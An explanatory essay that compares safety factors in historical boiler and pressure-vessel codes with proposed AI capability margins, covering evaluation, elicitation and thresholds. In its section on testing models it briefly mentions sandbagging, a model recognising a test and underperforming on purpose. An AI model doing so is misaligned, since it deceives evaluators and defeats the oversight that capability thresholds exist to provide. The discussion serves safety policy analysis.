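# Numeric safety factors in building and pressure-vessel codes, and whether AI capability margins can be set the same way

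## What a safety factor does, and what an AI capability margin would have to do

A factor of safety is the strength of a part divided by the maximum load that a designer or a code lets it carry. If a steel rod breaks under a pull of 50 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of five tonnes, and the rules permit a pull of at most 10 kN, the rod has a factor of safety of 5. Building codes and the codes for boilers and other pressure vessels (closed containers that hold a gas or liquid under pressure) have long included such factors.

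AI developers and their regulators have begun to want a similar margin. Developers test new models for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they set in advance a level of ability at which further safeguards apply. Because tests can miss part of what a model can do, some developers keep a gap, called a capability margin, between the level they measure and the level they fear. Whether anyone can set this margin the way engineers set a safety factor depends on what the safety factor is based on.

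### Strength, stress and the ways a part can fail

A thick rod bears more load than a thin one of the same steel, so engineers compare materials by stress, which is force divided by the area that carries it. If the rod has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, it breaks at 500 newtons per square millimetre, or 500 megapascals (MPa). This breaking stress is the steel's ultimate strength. The steel starts to stretch permanently at a stress well below that, called its yield strength, say 300 MPa here. A limit of 10 kN on the rod means an allowable stress of 100 MPa, the highest stress the code permits in service.

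The same rod under the same load has a factor of 5 against breaking and 3 against permanent stretching, so a factor quoted without the strength it refers to is incomplete. In a lecture on soil and foundation engineering, Lacasse (2022) recalled the engineer Peter Lumb's 1966 remark that there is no such thing as "the" factor of safety, and that anyone who uses one should define it clearly.

A failure mode is one way a thing can fail. The rod can snap when pulled. When pushed, a slender rod bows sideways and buckles, often at a much smaller force. A load repeated many thousands of times can crack it by fatigue at a stress below yield, and cold steel with a flaw can break suddenly with hardly any stretching, which engineers call brittle fracture. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains that a safety factor typically protects against one failure mode, so a part may need one factor against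 permanent deformation and another against fatigue. The rod's factor of 5 on breaking strength therefore doesn't measure its safety against buckling.

Hansson also distinguishes safety factors, which multiply, from safety margins, which add. The minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft is a margin in his sense. In AI, people use "margin" for both, and most of the numbers they have proposed are factors.

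### What the number has to cover

On the standard accounts of structural mechanics that Hansson summarises, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw;
2. material worse than the designer foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism;
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

Wear belongs with them, since a boiler plate that has corroded for twenty years is thinner than the plate in the drawing.

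The first two items are variation, which people can measure. A steel mill can pull several hundred rods until they break and record the scatter, and weather stations keep records of wind and snow. Engineers can use such data to estimate how often a weak part will meet a heavy load. They usually summarize the result with the reliability index, β, which is the distance between average strength and average load, counted in standard deviations of their combined uncertainty. Lacasse showed two cases with the same factor of 1.5, one with small uncertainty and one with large, whose probabilities of failure were very different. A simple calculation shows the same effect. Suppose strength and load have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with averages of 15 and 10, so the factor is 1.5. If the combined standard deviation is 1.25, β is 4 and the load exceeds the strength about once in 30,000 cases.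 If the standard deviation is 5, β is 1 and the load exceeds the strength about once in six cases.

Even measurable variation is hard to measure at the extremes, because records of them are short. Yet this is where failures happen, when an unusually weak part meets an unusually heavy load. Hansson notes that experimental data on materials are often insufficient to distinguish between the gamma and lognormal distributions, which agree closely in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails. This is a large part of why designers still use safety factors for hazards that they would, in theory, rather treat by probability.

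The other three items on the list are forms of ignorance. Even a very large sample of rods can't reveal an error in the formula the designer applied to all of them, or the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen. Hansson doubts that a calculation could ever accurately account for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that safety factors remain indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. This is a good argument for keeping a reserve, but it doesn't help a designer choose between a reserve of 3 and a reserve of 5. That choice has to draw on something else, such as how earlier parts with the same reserve have performed.

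Codes also differ in how much they leave to the designer. A prescriptive code states what to build or which number to meet, such as a rule that the stress in a rod shall not exceed one fifth of its ultimate strength. A performance-based code states the result, such as a building that stays standing in an earthquake of a given size, and leaves the designer to show that the design will achieve it. An inspector can check a prescriptive rule with a ruler and a table, but checking a performance-based rule requires someone who can judge the designer's evidence.

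### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It may be a set of questions, a task in a simulated computer network, a session in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, or a trial of whether people do better at a task with the model than without it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safeguards or legal duties apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

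Capability is a proxy for harm, and a limit on harm itself, such as aviation has, would be more direct. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They regard such risk thresholds as better in principle, but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the difference between the two fields to aviation having empirical data and "well-understood failure modes", while AI has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways.

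Both works also describe thresholds based on training computation, but propose using them only as a first filter. Training computation is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for risk. Some developers use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, as a rough scale of capability.

A developer may set the threshold at the wrong level of ability or misjudge where a model stands relative to it. A capability margin deals with the second error. If harm begins well below the threshold, even a perfect measurement of the model will not show that the threshold is too high.

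A model's measured capability depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability in a test. The same model does better with well-written prompts, tools such as a web browser, more computation for each answer, or extra training on the task (fine-tuning). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It adds that the result can always be improved further, so evaluators have no clear point at which they have done enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

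A test score is therefore only a lower bound on ability, since a model that fails a task might have completed it with a better prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They cite a case in which better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) raised one model's success at exploiting a class of software flaw from 5% to 71%. A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ability can grow after the test even if the model doesn't change. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raises the possibility that a model will use later models as tools.

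The engineers' distinction between variation and ignorance also applies to AI capability margins. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart accept a statistical prediction that it will do about as well on other questions from the same set, which is like pulling more rods from one batch. That prediction doesn't cover how the score translates to an attack on a real network, or how much more a cleverer evaluator would have got out of the model.

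### A margin of the form T/M

The capability margins that resemble safety factors all use the same arithmetic as the rod. Let T be the threshold, s the ability that the test measured and a the model's actual ability. Suppose that tests understate ability by at most a factor of M, so that a is at most M × s. The developer can then be sure that a is below T if s is below T/M, so safeguards or duties should begin when s reaches T/M. If the threshold is a task that would take a skilled person 50 hours, and tests may understate ability by a factor of up to 5, duties begin when the model's measured ability reaches 10-hour tasks.

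The formula requires several things, including a scale on which division makes sense, such as hours of skilled work or effective compute. The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is unsuitable because a fifth of 80% is 16%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing when each question has four options. On such a test, a developer has to subtract a margin or describe the lower level in words. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and "within a certain margin of it", so that evaluators can see a model's progress.

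M also has to be an upper limit on how much tests miss, not an average. If tests usually underestimate capability by a factor of 2 and occasionally by a factor of 10, a developer that sets M at 2 will sometimes let through a model far over the threshold.

How large that limit must be depends on the danger. For misuse, it depends on how much ability an attacker could draw out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle draw out more than attackers, because evaluators can fine-tune the model and test versions without safety training. An evaluator with that advantage would need only a small M. The advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state. If the danger is a model acting on its own, they argue, the limit doesn't depend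 on an attacker's skill, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator found.

The margin must also cover growth in ability between tests. If tests may miss a factor of 4 and ability may double before the next test, the combined factor is 8 and duties begin at T/8. Barnett and Thiergart call the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability a "safety buffer", and find the idea stated explicitly in early policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They object that the gap may be smaller than developers expect, or absent, if the warning signs and the dangerous ability arrive together. This objection is serious because dividing T by M works only if ability rises from T/M to T slowly enough for a test to catch it in between.

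European rules already require a safety margin but don't give a number for it. The EU's code of practice offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, commits signatories to a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must take into account improvements in capability after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and the chance that somebody gets round the safeguards. Developers must report the details to the EU's AI Office. They must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. In engineering terms, the chapter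 is a performance-based code. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping "conservative safety margins", which leaves open how large those margins should be.

### "At least" is good news for a boiler and bad news for a model

Before a new pressure vessel enters service, its maker can run a proof test by filling it with water, raising the pressure above anything planned for service, and checking whether it holds. If it holds, its strength is at least the test pressure. *Reliability of Service‐Proven Structures* treats such a result as direct information on strength, which raises the estimate of the structure's reliability. However, the test covers only one kind of load on one day, and Bartlett (2019), in *Reliability of Structures that Pass Imperfect Proof Load Tests*, reports a feeling among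 practitioners that "you can always pass a proof load test". Even so, the owner needs the strength to be greater than the working load, and passing the test gives evidence of a minimum strength above that load.

A capability test also gives a lower bound, showing that the model can do at least this task at least this often. But safety here requires an upper bound on the ability, which the test doesn't provide. If the model reaches the threshold in the test, the developer knows that the safeguards are due. If it falls short, the developer still needs to know the most the model can do. A boiler maker who applies a factor of safety adds distance to a limit that tests have partly established, whereas the upper limit on an AI model's ability comes entirely from M and is a guess if M is a guess.

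Engineers also know what load would break the rod, because they got the figure of 50 kN by pulling similar rods until they broke. Evaluators have no equivalent measurement, because nothing in a test shows that a model has reached the limit of what it can do.

M must therefore be based on evidence from outside the test it corrects. The people who wrote the rules for boilers, steel frames and earthquakes also had to choose numbers, or decide to do without them, before they understood everything that could go wrong. What did they know by then about loads, materials, failure modes and how earlier designs had performed? Does anyone yet know as much about the abilities that AI tests leave out?

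## The French boiler formula of 1828 and the British reliance on inspection

In July 1828 the French mining administration sent the country's prefects a formula for the thickness of a boiler wall, t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3. Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, knows of no earlier equation that fixed the legal form of a technical object. France had only about two hundred steam engines when it began to regulate them, and none had yet exploded there. Britain had thousands of boilers and frequent explosions, but it set no wall thickness and came to rely on inspectors. The two countries' records allow a rough comparison between a large fixed margin and a smaller one that inspectors regularly checked.

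### From a ban to a pressure test

High-pressure engines, which worked at more than twice the pressure of the atmosphere, appeared in France in 1815. They got two or three times as much work out of the coal as ordinary engines, but the Paris press was reporting explosions in Britain and the United States. In March 1822 the interior minister, Corbière, forbade high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any home, which in practice kept them out of cities. (A later paper by the same historian, Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, puts the ban in 1823, but the Paris health council was already arguing about it in the summer of 1822.)

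The council, which usually sided with industry, refused to apply the ban. It pointed out that a worker could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to the safety valve, so the minister's reasoning threatened every steam engine in the city. In July it authorised one boiler on the owner's promise to keep the pressure below two atmospheres. The prefect of police rejected the promise because nobody could monitor it, and insisted that the machine's construction had to make it safe.

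Corbière withdrew the ban and consulted the Academy of Sciences. In April 1823 its commission, which included Laplace and Ampère, proposed a second safety valve out of the worker's reach and two metal discs that would melt if the boiler got too hot. The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, which the king signed that October, made both compulsory. It also required a metre-thick wall between the boiler and the neighbours and a yearly visit by a state mining engineer. Before sale, each boiler had to withstand a test at five times its working pressure.

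To choose alloys for the discs, the Academy had to know the temperature of steam at each pressure. Its physicists ran a glass tube twenty metres up the tower of a Paris school and set out to measure this relation up to 24 atmospheres. Becquey, the director general of mines, told the prefects in an 1825 circular, *Machines à vapeur à haute pression*, that the rules for the discs and the pressure test had required exact and repeated experiments.

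Nobody measured the strength of iron plate nearly as precisely as the pressure in a boiler. When the government's steam-engine commission decided in 1827 to standardise plate thickness, three engineers tested the metal at what they called a "dark red" heat, without measuring the temperature. According to Fressoz, the strength of plate varied too much with quality and heat to fit any simple law.

### What the formula required

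In the formula, t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the inside diameter in centimetres, and n is the working pressure in atmospheres. An engineer stamped this pressure on the boiler. The formula uses n − 1 because the outside air presses on the boiler with one atmosphere. A boiler one metre across, working at 5 atmospheres, needed walls 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 mm thick, which matches the official table.

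The 7.2 mm is there to hold the pressure. The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. Four atmospheres are about 0.405 MPa, so the stress in 7.2 mm of iron in this boiler is 0.405 × 1,000 / (2 × 7.2), or about 28 MPa. This stress is the same for every boiler, because this part of the thickness is proportional to both diameter and pressure. Wrought iron breaks at roughly 300 MPa when cold, so the factor of safety is a little over 10.

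Fressoz also reaches a factor of ten, but calculates it differently. He says the wall had to resist twice the test pressure, which was five times the working pressure. (His later paper has the wall resisting ten times its "theoretical breaking point", which must be a slip for working pressure.) The instruction that the administration issued with the formula implies a factor of nine. It called for walls that could resist three times the test pressure, and an ordinance of May 1828 had already cut the test pressure for wrought iron and rolled copper from five times the working pressure to three, while leaving it at five for cast iron.

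The administration wanted this gap between test and strength because a severe test could damage the boiler. Metal pulled too close to its breaking point may be weaker afterwards without showing a crack, so a thin boiler could pass the test but be left in worse condition. According to the instruction, the walls French makers had been building were generally too thin for the fivefold test but seemed adequate for the threefold one. The coefficient 0.018 depended partly on the new test and partly on a ratio between steam pressure and plate strength that the officials had drawn from "practical considerations", so it reflected existing workshop practice as well as the experiments.

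The last 3 mm gave a low-pressure boiler enough metal to hold its shape and made up for strength that the plate would lose through bending, heat and wear. In Hansson's terms it is a margin, because it adds the same amount to every wall, while the rest of the formula contains a factor. With the full 10.2 mm, the stress in a new boiler falls to about 20 MPa and the factor rises to about 15. Both figures are for sound plate. The formula has no separate term for the riveted joints, which are weaker than the plates they connect.

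The required thickness was so large for two reasons. First, the administration refused to distinguish between commercial grades of plate, so one thickness had to be safe for bad iron as well as good. The instruction warned that quality varied from sheet to sheet and even within a sheet. Copper is weaker than iron, but it was more uniform, and the instruction allowed makers to use the same thickness for both. Second, boilers wore out with use. The government meant to secure safety at the factory, with only a yearly visit afterwards, so a new boiler needed enough extra metal to allow for years of corrosion.

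The instruction also capped plate thickness at about 14 mm, because practical men held that fire damaged thicker plate. At 8 atmospheres, this limited a boiler's diameter to 87 cm. Beyond that limit, a maker had to choose a narrower boiler or a lower pressure, because thicker plate would have reduced the risk of bursting but introduced another kind of failure.

### Britain without a thickness rule

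Parliament considered boiler rules before France did, but in 1817 it rejected a bill to impose a safety standard on steamboat boilers. Thousands of boilers were already in use in Britain, so a rule for all of them would have been impractical, and a rule for new ones alone would have favoured owners of old equipment. Manufacturers also argued that the technology was changing too fast for any fixed standard, and that owners had every reason to keep their own boilers from exploding. Britain regulated steamboat boilers in 1852 and boilers on land only in 1902.

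The owners' interest did not prevent several dozen explosions a year. In 1854, when the government was threatening to standardise industrial boilers, the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association. It recommended a factor of safety of five, half the French figure. Fairbairn doubted that prescribing thickness was useful, because he thought safety depended more on the quality of the metal. He also opposed insurance because he feared it would make owners careless. Instead, he offered members five visits a year from a qualified engineer.

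Few owners joined, and in the 1860s the association had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its care. Its chief engineer had left in 1859 to start the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which was insuring more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. Competitors followed, and by the 1880s about half of Britain's boilers were insured.

Insurers answered Fairbairn's reasonable worry about careless owners with frequent inspections. The Steam Boiler Insurance Company charged 20 shillings a year for each boiler, of which 17 paid for inspection and 3 for insurance. Its engineers visited five times a year and went inside the boiler once a year. They recorded how corrosion was progressing and proposed repairs. The premium depended on the boiler's size and, above all, its age. In France, as Fressoz describes, a mining engineer came once a year, looked at the outside, and generally checked that the devices required by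 law were in place.

Suppose a boiler one metre across works at 5 atmospheres, its iron breaks at 300 MPa, and corrosion thins the wall evenly by a quarter of a millimetre a year. The boiler bursts at its working pressure when the wall is down to about 0.7 mm. The French wall of 10.2 mm would reach that thickness in 38 years, while a 3.4 mm wall, which has a safety factor of exactly five, would reach it in 11. The French rule therefore adds about 27 years if the corrosion stays even. Real corrosion can pit one spot much faster, and the owner can't detect this from the thickness specified in the original design.

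French mining engineers recognised four causes of boiler explosions, namely wear, an overloaded safety valve, a low water level and faulty construction. Extra thickness gives some protection against an overloaded valve, but when the water runs low the fire can heat the plate red-hot, which the calculation did not allow for. Some boilers burst in stranger circumstances, while cooling or just as a valve opened, and engineers proposed explanations ranging from electricity to hydrogen forming on hot metal.

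Official reports made these causes look better understood than they were. The mining engineers gave a cause for all but four of 58 French explosions between 1827 and 1848, although the stoker was often dead and the workshop destroyed. They blamed workers for a third of the explosions, while English insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for only a tenth. Fressoz attributes part of the difference to the investigators' interests. A mining engineer who found a worn-out boiler was reporting a failure of his own supervision. British insurers, who sold policies to owners, had a commercial reason to want owners held liable. Neither set of reports reliably shows how many explosions a thicker wall would have prevented.

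### What the explosion rates show

In the 1860s French and British boilers exploded at about the same rate, around 6 a year for every 10,000. For British boilers under insurers' inspection the rate was about 2. As insurance spread from the 1870s, the British rate fell. Fressoz also gives rates of explosions and deaths for 1882–92, which appear to be annual averages. The last column divides the deaths by the explosions:

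| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

The table can't show whether a factor of ten was better than five, because France had dropped its thickness rule in 1865. The figures for the 1860s are more useful, since most French boilers in use then had been built under the rule. They show no advantage for the larger factor. But many owners had ignored the French rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin found the compulsory melting discs on only four of the twenty boilers in his department. A comparison between countries therefore measures the effect of the French rules as owners followed them, and may show little about how safe boilers with the full required thickness were.

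The British rates also rest on guesses, because nobody took a census of British boilers. Estimates for the 1860s run from 80,000 to 90,000. Fifty explosions a year would mean a rate of 6.3 per 10,000 boilers on the lower count and 5.6 on the higher. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 6 and 2, but large enough to make the near-tie between Britain and France in the later table meaningless.

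Selection is a bigger problem for the insurers' figure. An owner who paid for five inspections a year was probably more careful than one who paid for none, and his boiler might have been safer even without inspection. If half of British boilers were insured in the 1880s and those boilers still exploded at a rate of 2, the uninsured half must have exploded at a rate of nearly 8 to produce the national figure of 4.9. Some of that difference would be due to inspection and some to the kind of owner who avoided it. The fall in the national rate as insurance spread is better evidence for inspection, because sorting careful owners into one group can't by itself lower the national rate. Better boilers could still account for part of the fall.

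Countries also used their boilers differently. Many American boilers drove sawmills in remote forests, often with poor machinery and hardly any supervision. In France, the portable engines used to thresh grain in the fields were less safe than factory boilers. Countries may also have counted different events as explosions, since French explosions killed about one person each on average and British ones about half as many. On this evidence, regular inspection probably prevented explosions, and a factor of ten without much inspection had no clear advantage over a factor of five. The evidence is not enough to work out what either factor would have achieved under the other country's system.

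### Why France dropped the rule

By the 1860s French manufacturers objected, with good technical reason, that the formula ignored the quality of the plate, so a maker who bought stronger iron had to use just as much of it. The formula also required very thick sheets for large boilers with an internal furnace. Meanwhile, the state had handed so much of the inspection to industry that, in Fressoz's account, nobody was really applying the standard any more. A decree of January 1865 abolished the required thickness and the mining engineers' annual visit, but a second safety valve and a water-level indicator remained compulsory.

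Owners in Alsace founded an inspection association on the Manchester model in the same year, and others followed. In 1880 the government again made a yearly inspection compulsory, this time of both the inside and outside of the boiler, but did not specify who should do it. By the early twentieth century the associations were inspecting about 30% of France's 100,000 boilers.

Manufacturers also claimed that the thickness rule had held back French industry. The rule certainly required more iron, and French boilers did cost more. At a government inquiry in 1860, before a free-trade treaty with Britain, French makers worried that British rivals were producing boilers 30 to 40% more cheaply. But they blamed the price of coal and metal, the size of British workshops and the greater use of machine tools there. They didn't blame the safety rules, although they faced new foreign competition and had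 good reason to mention a handicap that their own government could remove.

France had far fewer steam engines than Britain in the 1860s, about 25,000 against 80,000, but it was also less industrialised and its coal was more expensive. The number of French engines had grown more than a hundredfold since the early 1820s, mostly while the formula was in force. Growth might have been faster without the formula, but it didn't stop manufacturers from adopting steam.

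The French formula may even have encouraged a better boiler. It makes the part of the wall thickness that holds the pressure proportional to the diameter. At 5 atmospheres, a cylinder one metre across needs 7.2 mm, and a tube 10 cm across needs 0.72 mm. After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed the water-tube boiler, in which water circulates through narrow tubes over the fire, so it needs no large, thick shell. Belleville advertised his boilers as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy chose them for its cruisers. Fressoz thinks the French emphasis on thickness played an important part in this invention. Another possible reason is costly coal, which favoured efficient high-pressure engines, and his evidence doesn't separate the two. Even so, the case is evidence against the claim that a fixed margin must prevent new designs.

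### The American Steamboat Acts

The United States regulated steamboat boilers long before it had general rules for boilers on land. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons from this history for AI regulation, describes three Acts of Congress, each passed after a disaster.

In April 1838 the four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded together at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. That July Congress passed an Act requiring owners to get a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local district judge. The inspector had to find the hull sound and the boilers safe, but Congress didn't define "safe", so one inspector might accept what another rejected. People who knew enough to judge a boiler often had money in the business, which disqualified them.

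The Act of 1852 supplied much of the missing detail. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required a water-pressure test, and forbade crews to exceed the pressure on the inspector's certificate. It also introduced licences for pilots and engineers. Local officials still enforced the rules. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, far beyond its capacity, exploded near Memphis. According to the note, more than 1,700 people died. The 1852 rules already prohibited a boiler in that condition, so requiring a larger margin would not have corrected the failure to enforce them.

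In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for its inspectors and the power to investigate accidents. The Act also updated the boiler specifications, extended licensing to ships' masters and other officers, and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. None of the three Acts covered boilers on land. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not publish its rules for those boilers until 1914, with a factor of safety of five.

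## The American boiler code: how a factor of five became 3.5

On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building collapsed. Broken beams trapped many workers who had survived the blast, and burning coals from the boiler started fires fed by leaking gas lines. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. According to *140 Years and Counting*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the explosion led Massachusetts to appoint a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908.

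American boilers had been exploding at a high rate for decades. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports more than 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade, the 1880s, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. These figures are consistent with the American explosion rate that Fressoz reports. Owners were also running their boilers at higher pressures. A typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850, about twice atmospheric pressure, to 80 psi in 1890.

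Ohio and then Michigan followed Massachusetts in adopting their own codes, and a boiler that met one state's rules could be illegal in another. Cook, a safety engineer for the state of California, writes in *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of the state's boiler rules, that this was difficult and expensive for manufacturers. They therefore had a commercial reason to want a single code.

### Who chose five

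ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed that code in 1911. He was also president of a boiler company and active in the American Boiler Manufacturers Association. The committee's chairman, John Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME describes the work as a volunteer effort by manufacturers, users, government agencies and other interested groups. Brennan records in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had earlier drawn up standards that the manufacturers' association then adopted.

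ASME published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. Some manufacturers opposed its limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted inspection rules different from those for stationary boilers. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of underhand dealings and of trying to sabotage his company.

The code required a factor of safety of five for new boilers. None of these histories gives a calculation for that number, and the committee probably inherited it. Fairbairn's association in Manchester had recommended five about half a century earlier. Massachusetts also required five for new boilers under its own rules, and Stevens came from the board that wrote them. But according to the magazine Farm Collector, the factors used in the steam era varied between manufacturers, and even between models from the same manufacturer.

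The committee had a lot of experience to draw on, because insurers' engineers had been inspecting the insides of American boilers for almost fifty years. The foreword to a later part of the code, ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), gives the aim as "reasonably certain protection of life and property", with a margin for deterioration so that a vessel has a reasonably long safe life. It names advances in design and materials and "the evidence of experience" as grounds for changing the rules, but doesn't mention a target probability of failure.

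### How states turned the code into law

ASME is a private society and can't compel anyone to follow its code. California's Industrial Accident Commission gave the code legal force in January 1917 by printing it in full in the state's safety orders. When the commission revised the orders in 1925, it declared the code part of them and sold copies of the code for $1.30.

The commission had first asked two unpaid committees, one in San Francisco and one in Los Angeles, to draft the orders. The San Francisco committee had members from a boiler manufacturer, the Hartford insurance company, Standard Oil as a user of boilers, the city's public works board and the unions of boilermakers and steam engineers. Western manufacturers worried that eastern firms would dominate the market under a national code. But according to Cook, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years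 after adoption than in the previous ten, and at 30% lower cost.

In 1919 chief inspectors from states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly. By the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law. Massachusetts kept its board, but Massachusetts General Laws' *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021) lets the board write rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization". A state that adopts the code this way also adopts the safety factor ASME's volunteers have agreed on.

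### Old boilers and cracks that nobody could see

A factor of five for new boilers did not settle what to do about the old ones. An inspector can't thicken the wall of a boiler that is already in service, so a higher factor means a lower permitted pressure. Cook reproduces a table from 1921 of the factors that states and cities applied. These are some of its entries:

| Jurisdiction | Lap seam, up to 5 years old | Over 10 years | Over 15 years | Over 20 years | Butt strap | Second-hand, lap seam | New boiler |
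|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wisconsin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| California | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| New York | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Massachusetts | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| British Columbia | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 plus penalties | 6.3 | 4 plus penalties |

In a lap seam, one edge of the plate overlaps the other and rivets hold them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being a true circle, so the plate bends a little whenever the pressure changes, and cracks can start inside the overlap, where an inspector couldn't see them. In a butt-strap joint, the two edges meet and the maker rivets strips of plate over them, which keeps the shell round.

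Suppose a lap-seam boiler in Massachusetts has a calculated bursting pressure of 600 psi. The state permits 120 psi for the first ten years, 109 psi after ten years, 104 after fifteen and 100 after twenty. If the owner sells the boiler and it is installed elsewhere, the limit is 75 psi. The sale may not have changed the plate's condition, but the new owner's inspector knows less about how the boiler has been used. California applied its highest factor, 5.5, when nobody could determine a boiler's age. In 1925 California defined age as time under steam, which tracks wear more closely than the date of manufacture does.

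These numbers were partly a substitute for information and partly a matter of judgment. Massachusetts raised the factor as a boiler aged and Wisconsin didn't, though lap seams presumably crack no faster in Massachusetts. Most states accepted a lower factor for a fairly young lap-seam boiler already in use than for a new boiler. Cook doesn't explain this. A new boiler needs extra metal because it will lose some over its life, and regulators may also have been reluctant to lower the pressure allowed in boilers that had worked for years.

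ASME did the same in its own rules. The 1943 edition of its rules for unfired pressure vessels, issued in 1944, required a factor of at least 8 for lap seams on certain small domes. It also multiplied the allowable stress in steel castings by 0.7, because castings can have hollows, which raised the usual factor of five to about 7.1. According to a note to the table of stresses, ASME was considering other multipliers "in proportion to the degree of inspection", including X-ray inspection, which would let a maker who inspected the inside of a casting use less metal.

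### Five, four, and five again

ASME adopted its first rules for unfired pressure vessels, such as air tanks and chemical tanks, in 1925. These rules form Section VIII of the code, and Division 1 now covers most of these vessels. Division 2 permits lower factors but requires more analysis. The factor on ultimate strength changed several times, and some of the dates are hard to establish.

The printed rules of 1943 set the allowable stress in rolled steel at one fifth of its ultimate strength, so a steel with an ultimate strength of 70,000 psi was allowed a stress of 14,000 psi. However, *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017), a report for the American pipeline regulator, reproduces a history in which ASME cut the factor from 5 to 4 during the Second World War to save steel. The history comes from Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder's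 1998 guide to the boiler code.

Both can be right if the wartime factor was an exception to the printed rules. In DK44's Eng-Tips forum thread *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, one engineer attributes the cut to Code Case 979 (a ruling that ASME issued between editions). He recalls that it allowed a factor of 4 only if the maker met additional requirements, and that ASME also relied on good experience in the 1930s with boilers that had a factor of 4 and were inspected every year. Another engineer traces the 4 to a separate code that ASME and the American Petroleum Institute published in 1934 and merged into Section VIII in the early 1950s.

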